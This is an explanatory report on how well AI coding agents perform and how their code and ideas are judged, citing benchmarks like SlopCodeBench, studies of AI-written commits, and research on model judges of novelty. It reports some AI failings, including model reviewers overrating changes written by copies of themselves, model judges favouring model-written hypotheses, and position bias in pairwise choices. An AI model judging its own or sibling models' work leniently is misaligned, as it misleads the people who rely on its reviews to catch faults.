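| Later bug fixes | Faults that someone found | Undiscovered faults, and whether the new code caused the bug |
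| Surviving lines | How soon people rework the code | Why they changed it or left it alone |
| Success of a later change | Whether others can build on the code | Problems that this particular change doesn't touch |

The choice of agent may matter more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests for 90 days after merging and found that five agents differed more from one another than from humans on several measures of quality and maintenance. Results for "AI-written code" can therefore depend on the mix of agents in the sample.

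### Grading an unexpected solution

All these measures become less reliable when a model solves a problem in an unusual way. Comparing its program with a reference answer is the weakest method. Suppose the reference for the close-numbers task sorts the list first, which brings the closest numbers next to each other:

```python
def has_close(xs, t):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    for i in range(len(xs) - 1):
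        if abs(xs[i] - xs[i + 1]) < t:
            return True
    return False
```

CodeLlama's wrong program is identical to the reference solution except that it lacks the line that sorts the list. Its correct program compares every pair and looks quite different from the reference. A similarity score would therefore rank the wrong program above the correct one.

Tests can be just as unfair if they depend on how the original author solved the problem. One task in SWE-bench Verified requires a tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data to expect. Its tests try to load the function `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem report, so a valid solution that uses any other name fails. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes a similar case from SWE-bench Pro, in which an agent put logic directly where the program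 needed it instead of in a separate helper function. The solution was correct, but it failed because the tests tried to load the helper.

Such tests can make a novelty prompt look harmful when it isn't. For example, a plain prompt and a novelty prompt might each produce 60 working programs out of 100. Of those 60, 6 use an unusual approach with the plain prompt and 36 do with the novelty prompt. If the tests wrongly reject half of the unusual ones, the measured success rates are 57% and 42%, so the novelty prompt seems to lower the success rate by 15 points when the true rates are equal. The contest problems in NeoCoder largely avoid this error because their tests check only a program's output.

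FrontierCode makes room for valid but unusual solutions in two ways. Each task's author writes a valid solution that differs from the standard one, and loosens the criteria if that solution fails. For some tasks, a language model also adapts the tests to the names and wording that the agent chose, but it could change a test so much that the test accepts a mistake.

Measuring only what the program achieves is safer. *FrontierCS* (2025) did this for 156 problems with no known best solution, scoring each answer by quality instead of pass or fail. For its successor, *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed the most important code from the software of 48 published computer science papers and asked agents to write something better. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of them. Beating the published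 code shows that the new code is better, but not that the idea behind it is original.

A task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 applies the same principle to ordinary software. The agent must write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. The checks compare the replacement's answers with those of NetworkX on many kinds of network and require it to be at least 5,000 times as fast, regardless of how it works.

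A programmer with a small codebase can do much the same by keeping a slow, simple version of a function and comparing its output with the new version's on thousands of random inputs. For the close-numbers function, random lists would soon expose the missing sort, while any correct method would pass. This works only where a simple version exists to define the right answer. A new feature has none, so someone has to decide what it should do before any test can check it.

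## How good is AI-written code in small codebases?

On small programs, the best coding agents usually get the main features right but miss some of the details, and their code becomes more repetitive and tangled as they add to it. It is less clear whether people would have written better code, because studies comparing AI-written and human code disagree, and hardly any report separate results for small projects.

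A model can read most of a small codebase before changing anything, so it should be less likely to overlook an existing function or break something in a distant file. But small projects often have few tests, and the owner is often the only reviewer, so mistakes can go unnoticed. The owner may also not have written down the project's conventions.

### Karpathy's experience with nanochat

In October 2025, Karpathy described in detail what went wrong when he used AI agents to build nanochat. He had called two of them, Claude Code and Codex, "net unhelpful" for the project (Willison, 2025). The whole program fit in one prompt, so its size can't explain the problems.

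The models had difficulty with code that departed from common practice. Nanochat trains a language model on eight graphics processors, which have to combine their results at every step. Most programs use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written his own routine, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also used outdated functions and added error handling suited to commercial software, although he had deliberately kept the code simple. He could clean up the result, but then using the models saved him no effort.

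They helped more with routine code and with rewriting one part of the program in Rust, which he knew less well. He fully understood the Python version of that part and had tests to check the Rust version.

This is one expert's report on models that are now more than a year old, and nanochat is less conventional than most small programs. Still, the report suggests that when an existing program is unusual, a model's usual coding patterns can cause errors, even if nobody asks the model for anything new.

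By January 2026, Karpathy had gone within months from writing 80% of his code by hand to having agents write 80% of it, according to Code with Andrea (2026). In February he wrote that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (Willison, 2026).

Karpathy continued to complain about bloat. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports that he called the change a "net huge improvement", but that agents still wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. Simple standing instructions had not fixed this. In a talk in April 2026, he still described their code as "very bloaty", according to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*.

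### Programs that agents keep extending

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of bloat as programs grow. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 steps. An agent first writes a program from scratch, then extends its own code at each later step to meet new requirements, with no record of the earlier conversation. Each program grows in three to eight steps, so the programs are small by most definitions.

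In one problem, an agent has to build a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to find text in Python files. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic repairs, and finally three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific code throughout the program will have to rewrite much of it later.

The agents see the requirements and some examples, but not the tests. In this respect the benchmark resembles a small project whose owner describes a feature and tries it out afterward.

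Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. They first give each function f a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f).

CC is cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of points where the function can branch, and SLOC is its number of lines of code. Erosion is then

erosion = (mass of functions with CC above 10) / (mass of all functions).

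Take this made-up function:

```python
def area(shape, a, b):
    if shape == "rectangle":
        return a * b
    elif shape == "triangle":
        return a * b / 2
    else:
        return 0
```

The function can branch at two points, so its complexity is 3. It has seven lines, so its mass is 3 × √7, or 7.9. If the other functions in the program have a total mass of 20 and none has a complexity above 10, erosion is 0.

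An agent now adds seven more shapes in the same way, at two lines each. The function's complexity rises to 10 and its mass to 45.8, but erosion is still 0 because only functions with complexity above 10 count. One more shape raises the complexity to 11 and the mass to 52.8, so erosion jumps to 52.8/72.8, or 0.73.

In a small program, one minor change can greatly affect the score. High erosion is not always a fault, since a long list of shapes is easy to read. It is more worrying when the branches do unrelated things.

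The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that break one of 137 rules against wasteful code or duplicate other lines. For example, a 100-line program has a verbosity of 0.40 if the rules flag 20 lines, 30 lines are duplicates, and 10 lines are in both groups.

### How the agents did

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models with a plain prompt, telling them only to solve the problem and keep track of the outside libraries they used. No agent met all the requirements of any problem. The table shows some of the stronger models.

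| Model | Steps passing all tests | Steps passing all new tests | Steps passing core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

Core tests cover what the requirements state or show in an example. The new tests add error handling and less obvious cases. "All tests" also includes every test from earlier steps, so a mistake the agent never fixes counts against it at every later step.

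GPT 5.5 passed all the new tests at 55 steps, but at only 29 of those did it also pass all the tests from earlier steps. At the other 26, the new features worked but something from an earlier step did not. Testing only the latest feature would have missed these faults.

In the first column, a single failure in an unusual case is enough to fail a step, so many users would find the programs better than the low scores suggest. For a personal tool, the core tests may be a better guide, but those results also got worse as the programs grew. Averaged over the models, the share of steps that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the cost of a step more than doubled. The agents' earlier code did not necessarily cause this decline, because later requirements may be harder.

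Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Nearly all the added verbosity came from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of rule violations grew by only 0.3%.

In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard Python tool to read the user's options. By the eighth and last step, the function had 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The model had replaced the standard tool with its own code, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches.

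The benchmark offers little evidence that erosion made the next step fail, although such code looks hard to extend. The correlation between a program's erosion and its success at the next step was practically zero (−0.02), and erosion was only weakly correlated with the cost of that step (0.17). The number of lines was a better predictor of both success (−0.21) and cost (0.50). Over a few steps, an agent can apparently work with tangled code at some extra cost. A person who has to read the code may find it harder, but Orlanski and colleagues did not test that.

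### How people's programs compare

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects. The projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, while the agents' programs averaged 0.68 and 0.44. Only 18 of the projects were more verbose than the average agent program. One was the Transformers library, which repeats a lot of code because it keeps separate files for each type of model. A high verbosity score can therefore reflect a choice about how to organize a program.

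The human projects also declined more slowly. Erosion rose by 0.005 per sampled change in the typical human project and by 0.026 per step in the agents' programs. It rose in 53% of the human projects that could be compared over time and in 77% of the agents' runs. Verbosity rose in 68% of the human projects and 75.5% of the agents' runs, a much smaller difference.

These comparisons are uneven. Each benchmark step adds a substantial feature, while a change in a real project may fix only one line, and many other changes may lie between two sampled changes. The human projects also include programs of up to two million lines, where one complicated function hardly affects the erosion score. In a small program, one such function can account for most of the score.

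Size is probably not the whole explanation, though. The 114 projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars averaged 0.33 for erosion and 0.21 for verbosity, while the most popular projects averaged 0.37 and 0.19. Stars measure popularity rather than size, but the less popular projects are probably smaller on average, and they still scored far lower than the agents' programs. A fair test would have people write the same 36 programs under the same conditions.

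### What quality prompts changed

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked for better code. The "anti-slop" prompt banned giant functions and warned against faults such as needless defensive checks, variables used only once and long chains of conditions. The "plan-first" prompt listed many of the same faults, but told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it was correct and then tidy it.

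| Model | Prompt | Steps passing all tests | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Plain | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Plain | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT 5.5 | Plain | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
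| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt made the code considerably cleaner by these measures. Part of the gain is almost automatic, because the prompt names many of the faults the measures count. The creativity experiment by He and colleagues had the same weakness. Still, programmers do complain about these faults, and the specific prompt worked much better than Gricha's vague requests for quality.

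The cleaner code was no more correct. GPT 5.5 passed all the tests at 29 steps with the plain prompt, 18 with the anti-slop prompt and 16 with the plan-first prompt. Some of this drop could be due to chance, because the published results list only one run for each combination and the other two models dropped less or not at all. Results on the core tests hardly changed with the plan-first prompt and fell by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt.

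With either prompt, the code started out cleaner but still got worse by about 1.3 percentage points per step, much as before. The exception was GPT 5.4's code with the anti-slop prompt, which improved between the first step and the last. If erosion rose at the agents' average rate of 0.026 per step, GPT 5.5's anti-slop programs would take about 11 more steps to become as eroded as its plain-prompt programs. A cleaner start may therefore be enough for a small tool that changes only a few times, but a program under constant development would also need regular cleaning.

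Nobody has tested models on these problems with a prompt that asks for novelty. The newest model tested was GPT 5.5, so the results don't cover the stronger models released later in 2026.

### Does the size of the project matter?

The largest relevant dataset contains about 258,000 attempts by one open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, to resolve problems in existing software. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) analyzed 45,769 of the tasks, which came from 1,553 mostly Python projects and were attempted an average of 4.8 times each. The agent succeeded every time on 49.8% of the tasks, sometimes on 17.7%, and never on 32.5%.

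They then trained a program to predict whether the agent would solve a task at least once. It could use features of the correct repair, the project and the wording of the request. The AUC, the chance of ranking a solved task above an unsolved one, shows how much each group of features helped:

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Wording of the request | 0.599 |
| Project | 0.839 |
| Correct repair | 0.846 |
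| Repair and project | 0.861 |
| All three | 0.863 |

The agent failed more often when the correct repair deleted many lines or consisted of many edits that were far apart. It also failed more often in larger projects. The most informative project feature was the number of top-level folders, which reflects how widely the code is spread more than how much code there is. Scattered repairs were especially difficult in projects with many top-level folders.

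This supports the idea that small projects are easier, but the AUC of 0.839 overstates how much size matters. Al-Haque and Johnson had about 29 tasks per project and split them at random between training and testing. The prediction program could learn to identify a project by its exact number of files and folders, then base its predictions on the agent's success rate there. It would do well even if projects differed in difficulty for reasons unrelated to size. Testing it only on projects left out of the training data would check for this.

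The study gives no separate success rates for small, medium and large projects, so it doesn't show how much easier small ones are. It also measures only whether a repair passed the tests. Projects without tests could not appear in the data, which excludes many of the smallest programs.

The wording of the request seemed to matter little overall. But for tasks of medium difficulty, at least one wording feature was among the five strongest influences on the prediction in 70.3% of cases, compared with 6.8% for the hardest tasks. This suggests that clear wording helps most when a task is neither very easy nor very hard. The features describe grammar, such as unclear pronouns, so the result isn't evidence about requests for novelty.

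Code reviews offer another way to study the effect of codebase size. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 projects and counted how often a comment named existing code that the change had not touched. In one example, an agent had updated the documentation for evaluating data, and the reviewer pointed out that a different existing function was more commonly used. Such comments often supply knowledge that the agent lacked or overlooked.

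Reviewers named outside code in 6.5% of the comments, and the odds of this rose by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. If the share were 5% in a project with 100 files, it would be about 6.6% in one with 1,000. Farrag estimated how many matches were accidental, since larger projects contain more names that a comment could match by chance, and found that these did not explain the rise. Most of the rise occurred between small projects, with fewer than about 300 code files, and medium-sized ones.

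Human pull requests showed a similar pattern, so larger projects seem to require more background knowledge from everyone. The evidence doesn't show that project size affects agents more than humans. The effect is modest, and the method misses many references. All the projects had at least 100 stars and people who wrote review comments, so the results may not apply to a program with one owner and no reviewers.

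Projects differ in many ways besides size. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that differences between projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to resolve. Projects also varied more in how they handled agents' pull requests than human ones. A programmer may therefore learn more from trying an agent on a few typical tasks in their own project than from looking up its average score.

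### What AI-written changes leave behind

Benchmarks leave out the people who correct a model's code before and after accepting it. For *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) that five AI assistants had written or helped write in 6,299 projects. They ran automatic code checkers on the files before and after each commit and attributed a new warning to the commit if it was on a line the commit had changed.

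About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Of the 484,366 issues, 89.3% were code smells, which are signs of poor maintainability such as unused variables or code that silently ignores every error. Another 6.0% were likely bugs, and 4.7% were security risks. In one case, the agent Devin passed a value called `cache` that did not exist, so the program failed whenever that line ran. The maintainers took 42 days to fix it.

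All 28,931 likely bugs were in 1,650 commits, about 0.5% of the total. Most were uses of names that the program never defined, which an ordinary code checker can find in seconds. Running a checker after every change is an easy precaution for a small project with few tests.

Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. This figure doesn't measure how much AI-written code is faulty. It may also understate how many issues survive, because the team counted an issue as gone if someone had deleted the whole file, and because they searched all branches of each project, including side versions that may never have become part of the main program. Issues more than nine months old survived at about the same rate (22.8%) as those less than three months old (21.3%). This suggests that people remove most issues early or not at all, although the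 older issues also came from older models.

These figures have no human baseline, so they can't show whether AI-written commits are worse than others. The assistants also cleaned up existing code, removing slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but they added more likely bugs and security risks than they removed. Liu and colleagues write that the issues persist regardless of a project's size, but they publish no rates by size and excluded projects with fewer than 100 stars.

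The share of commits with issues ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, but this difference may reflect how people use the assistants more than the assistants' quality. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), which also lacks a human comparison, found that the size of the change largely explained the apparent differences in quality between agents.

### Studies with a human comparison

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared projects before and after they began accepting agents' pull requests, and used similar projects without such pull requests to estimate what would have happened otherwise. It separated 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools from 167 that had already used AI in their code editors.

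| Change after adopting agents | No earlier AI tool | Earlier AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% | +4% (could be chance) |
| Lines added per month | +77% | +1% (could be chance) |
| Code complexity | +35% | +35% |
| Code-checker warnings | +18% | +17% (could be chance) |

Complexity rose even after adjusting for the number of lines, and it rose by the same amount in projects that did not speed up, so the increase is not just due to having more code. However, some differences in complexity and warnings appeared before projects adopted agents, so the matching was imperfect. Projects that adopt agents may also be starting more ambitious work.

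Half of the projects with no earlier AI tool had 68 stars or fewer, so this study covers less popular software than most studies do. But it doesn't report results by project size. Every project that adopted agents also had at least ten pull requests from them, which excludes people who commit changes directly without review.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They found AI-written functions and files by searching for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", then compared them with human code of similar length, written in the same project before AI code first appeared there. The two had nearly the same structure. The AI-written code had fewer duplicated lines (14% versus 28%) and fewer warnings per thousand lines (10.0 versus 13.6), but about the same number of high-risk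 warnings.

The study compared AI-written and human code of about the same length, so it could not detect the fault that Karpathy describes, where a model writes 1,000 lines for a job that needs 100. Developers who label their AI-written code may also check it more carefully than others do. Over the following 30 to 90 days, people changed files with AI-written code more often than the comparison files, mostly because a few of the files with AI-written code needed repeated work.

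*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) also gives a favorable result. When a person fixed a bug in a file, the last change before the fix came from an AI less often than AI's share of all commits would predict. For Claude Code, the rate was a third of what was expected. But this counts only fixes by people, and a programmer who uses an agent to write code will probably use it to fix the bugs too. Agents may also work on files where bugs are rarer or harder to notice.

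Differences in supervision may explain part of the disagreement. Mao and colleagues studied code that people had chosen and often edited, while nobody corrected the programs in SlopCodeBench between steps. Agarwal and colleagues studied agents that submit whole changes, which is an intermediate level of supervision. Rahman and colleagues' results on how long code survives are weak evidence for the same pattern.

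A direct comparison would give people and agents the same tasks in the same projects. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for such a study, with no results yet. Agents will start from the original code and solve problems that developers solved before 2021, and the researchers will estimate how maintainability would have changed over successive releases. The 450 candidate projects are mature ones such as the Linux kernel, so even a clear result may not apply to a program that one person maintains.

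## Can human and model reviewers tell good novelty from bad?

The owner of a small program often has to judge an unusual change alone, sometimes without a useful test. The owner could ask a reviewer, but a review is a weaker safeguard than a good test. Experts often disagree about which new ideas are good, and models match experts' judgements only slightly better than chance unless trained to do so. Code reviewers can catch faults that tests miss, but AI tools now produce changes faster than people can read them.

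### How scientists and models rate new hypotheses

In the largest study of such judgements, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints (papers posted before formal review) to rate ideas close to their own work. A model extracted the puzzle each preprint addressed, and 26 models proposed hypotheses without seeing the scientists' own. Each scientist rated five of these for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

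The scientists preferred safe ideas. Probability influenced their willingness to pursue a hypothesis about two and a half times as much as novelty did. They were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, although they rated those as less novel. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue any of the hypotheses, however good the ideas were rated. Everyone knew the ideas came from models, so some of this may be reluctance to work on them for that reason. Either way, an expert can turn down an idea for reasons that have little to do with its merit.

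Bao and colleagues then gave three models the same instructions and rating scale. No model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any measure. A version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web did best. The models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Encouraging the models to use the extremes hardly changed this.

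A correlation of 0.35 is still somewhat useful for sorting many ideas. If ratings follow a bell curve, experts will rate such a judge's top tenth of ideas about 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.75 for a perfect judge's top tenth.

Model judges also favored ideas from models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave models' hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 for novelty and the authors' own hypotheses 4.36. DeepSeek-R1's averages were 7.30 and 6.20. The scientists in the survey rated only models' hypotheses, so we can't tell from their ratings whether this preference was wrong. But people may share it, since the experts recruited by Si and colleagues also rated model ideas as more novel before anyone carried them out.

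The models also seldom proposed that an expected effect was absent, which can be a valuable and surprising idea. Human authors proposed this in only 0.8% of papers, but in about nine-tenths of those cases none of the models did. The equivalent in programming is advice to leave the code alone, and Gricha's prompt for better code gave Claude no reason to offer it.

### Teaching a model the experts' taste

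Some scientists rate more strictly than others. To remove that difference, Bao and colleagues also took pairs of hypotheses rated by the same scientist and counted how often a judge preferred the one that scientist had rated higher. Random guessing would agree with the scientist half the time.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini with web search | 43% | 41% | 55% |
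| Best ready-made reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Model trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Model trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |

The o4-mini judge scored each hypothesis separately and often gave both nearly the same score, which probably explains the results below 50%. Model judges did better, at 53% to 61%, when they compared two hypotheses directly, but their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question.

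Automatic measures of novelty, such as the share of new word sequences or the distance in meaning from other texts, were also close to chance. Padmakumar et al. and Albalak et al. used similar measures to score originality on stories and everyday questions. The measures may work better there, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that an expert would find the output new.

The trained judges in the table learned to give each hypothesis a score s. The chance that a scientist prefers hypothesis A to hypothesis B is then

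P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 69% if A's score is 0.8 higher. Training fits the scores to the scientists' choices and pushes two scores further apart when the scientist's ratings differed more.

Reviewers of conference papers agreed with one another on 61% of pairs, so the trained judges did slightly better. This doesn't show that the judges are better than an expert, because the conference reviewers judged whole papers, including some in computer science and physics, which the survey did not cover, and no second scientist rated the survey's hypotheses. The trained judges also learned what scientists currently call novel or probable, which may differ from what turns out to be true.

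### Interesting on average, or to someone

Interest depends even more on who is judging. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate ten problems each, from 0 to 100, for interest and difficulty. The problems came from a set of 18, mostly taken or adapted from school competitions. Twelve models rated the same problems repeatedly.

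The models predicted people's average ratings well. The models' averages explained between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's averages, depending on the model. For comparison, the averages from one half of the people explained 72% of the variation in the other half's. The problems may have made this fairly easy, because they included "What is 28 + 13?", which is easy to tell apart from an interesting competition problem.

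Most models failed to reproduce the disagreement between people. If half of a group rates a problem 20 and the other half rates it 80, a model that always answers 50 matches the average, but each of its ratings would have to move 30 points to match the group's. On this measure, two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. The small Mistral 7B was 12.4 points from the human ratings, and GPT-5 was 21.2. Pooling several models' ratings reduced the distance to about 9, so a mixed panel may be a better guide to the range of opinion than one strong model.

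The reasoning models also barely distinguished interest from difficulty. Their difficulty ratings explained at least 90% of the variation in their interest ratings, compared with an average of 47% for individual people. If this also affects what the models write, someone who asks for a more interesting puzzle may just get a harder one.

The form of the question can also affect how well reviewers distinguish between items. Abdullahu and Grabner (2025), in *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, showed 1,000 photographs to people and to GPT-4o and asked whether each was interesting. Both said yes to nearly all of them. When people instead chose the more interesting of two photographs, at least four out of five agreed on 56% of the pairs, compared with 38% expected by chance.

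GPT-4o's choices between two photographs matched the majority of people 66% of the time, but only after the researchers discarded many unreliable answers. In 36% of pairs, it had picked whichever photograph came second. Anyone who asks a model to choose between two ideas should therefore ask again with the order reversed, and ignore the answer if it changes.

### Choosing between research proposals

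Newer models have the same weakness. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher scored, with strong confidence, at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers scored the same proposal higher an estimated 77% of the time.

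The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. That may be partly luck, because Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all 19 had guessed at random, the highest score would have been about 60% on average. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which suggests some real ability.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. There were too few pairs to prove that they are worse judges than Fable 5, but the scores are no evidence that progress on other tasks has improved this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 5.5 beat experts at choosing experiments in *TasteVal*, but it could see the results of each experiment before choosing the next.

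The researchers' 77% also needs context. Before discussion, they agreed on 53% of comparisons, hardly better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 49% across all comparisons and 68% where a researcher felt strongly confident, which was true of fewer than one in five. So most comparisons had no clear expert opinion for a model to match. A commenter on the online post about *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

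Changing the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions. If that figure and its overall accuracy of 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs.

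Those 18 pairs most resemble asking one model for ten original solutions and another to pick the best. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points, or only about three pairs. The gain is therefore uncertain, but hiding the original request is easy to try.

### More code for the same reviewers

Reading code can reveal faults that tests miss. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers rejected many AI-written changes that had passed the tests. But these maintainers had agreed to spend time on the reviews, and reviewers in a busy company may have much less time for each change.

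At the company that set out to double its output with AI, He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The company filled much of the gap with automatic review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
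| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number that received no written human comment roughly quadrupled.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell, which is reassuring, but developers still had more failures to deal with. Reverts per developer grew to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests per developer grew to 1.8 times theirs. Revert counts also leave out unnoticed faults, which may become more common when fewer people read the code closely.

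*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers on volunteer projects. Most said that they now received more pull requests and that low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a problem. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they fit the company's records.

None of this shows how many defects a reviewer catches. The direct way to measure that is to plant known bugs in a set of changes and count how many each reviewer reports. Retests of accepted code, like those in *Merged, Not Measured*, give only a rough idea of what gets through review.

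Automatic reviewers are too optimistic. The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested greatly overrated changes written by other copies of themselves. They may be lenient toward their own code or toward all code. We could tell which by having each model review the same mixture of its own and other models' changes. Using another company's model as the reviewer may not add much independence, because the three models in that study made mostly the same wrong predictions before the work began.

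### Real and interesting

Anthropic used a model's sense of what is interesting as a filter when it searched for security flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the process:

1. Claude rates each file in a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to have interesting bugs.
2. Separate agents each take one file, starting with the highest rated. They read the code, guess where a flaw might be and run the program to test the guess.
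3. Each agent reports either that it found no bug or that it found one, with steps to reproduce it.
4. A final agent receives the report and the request "Can you please confirm if it’s real and interesting?"

Human specialists then check the most serious reports before Anthropic contacts the maintainers.

A bad judgement of interest does little harm in the first step, because it only changes the order of the search. It can do more harm in the last step, because people may never see a report that the final agent rejects.

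Most of the evidence that a bug is real comes from other sources, before the final question. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because a tool called AddressSanitizer detects them when the program runs. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 112 such bugs in the Firefox browser, and all of them proved to be real. The team says the final question is meant to remove bugs that are technically valid but would affect hardly anyone.

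Two real bugs the team found show that a test that looks only for crashes can't determine how serious a bug is. A 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash any machine that answered ordinary network requests. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg could also cause a crash, but the team thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack and did not rate it as critical.

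Claude judged severity well in the cases that people checked. Specialists gave the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level in 98%. Security has an established scale for severity, but most other fields have no such scale for how interesting a finding is. The specialists mainly saw reports that Claude had already rated as serious, so these figures don't measure how many important bugs it dismissed.

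Judging how interesting a claim is can't replace checking whether it's true, because a false claim can be as dramatic as its author likes. Suppose a model produces 100 bug reports, of which 50 are real. Ten of the real ones would matter to users, and so would 25 of the false ones if they were true. If reviewers keep only these 35 interesting reports, the share that are real falls from 50% to 29%.

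A test that wrongly passes one in 25 false reports would reduce those 35 reports to 11, ten of them real. Running the test before judging interest leaves the same 11 on average but takes 100 tests instead of 35. So the order can depend on which check takes less effort, as long as both happen.

Asking in one question whether a bug is real and important also makes the answer harder to use, because a "no" could mean either that the bug is imaginary or that it is unimportant. It is clearer to ask one model to reproduce the bug and another how much it would matter if it were real. Mishra and colleagues separated the two judgments when they had models write competition problems, removing the invalid problems by hand before asking people how interesting the rest were.

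### Checks for one person

Suppose a model offers the owner of a small program a new caching method that supposedly makes searches 50 times as fast. The owner has one evening to decide whether to accept it.

The check with the best evidence behind it is a test that could fail. Many of the tests examined in *Merged, Not Measured* also passed on the old code, so the owner should run the new test on the old version and confirm that it fails. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a 2025 guide for people who believe they have made a discovery with a model's help, recommends writing down the expected result before running an experiment. Here, the owner would decide beforehand which searches to time and the smallest speed-up worth having. The owner also needs a test that changes the data between two identical searches, because a faulty cache can return old results very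 quickly.

In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) similarly advises programmers to submit changes with evidence that they work. Some claims can't be tested this way. Two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in Claude's attack on AES, and someone with one evening would do better not to use a claim like that.

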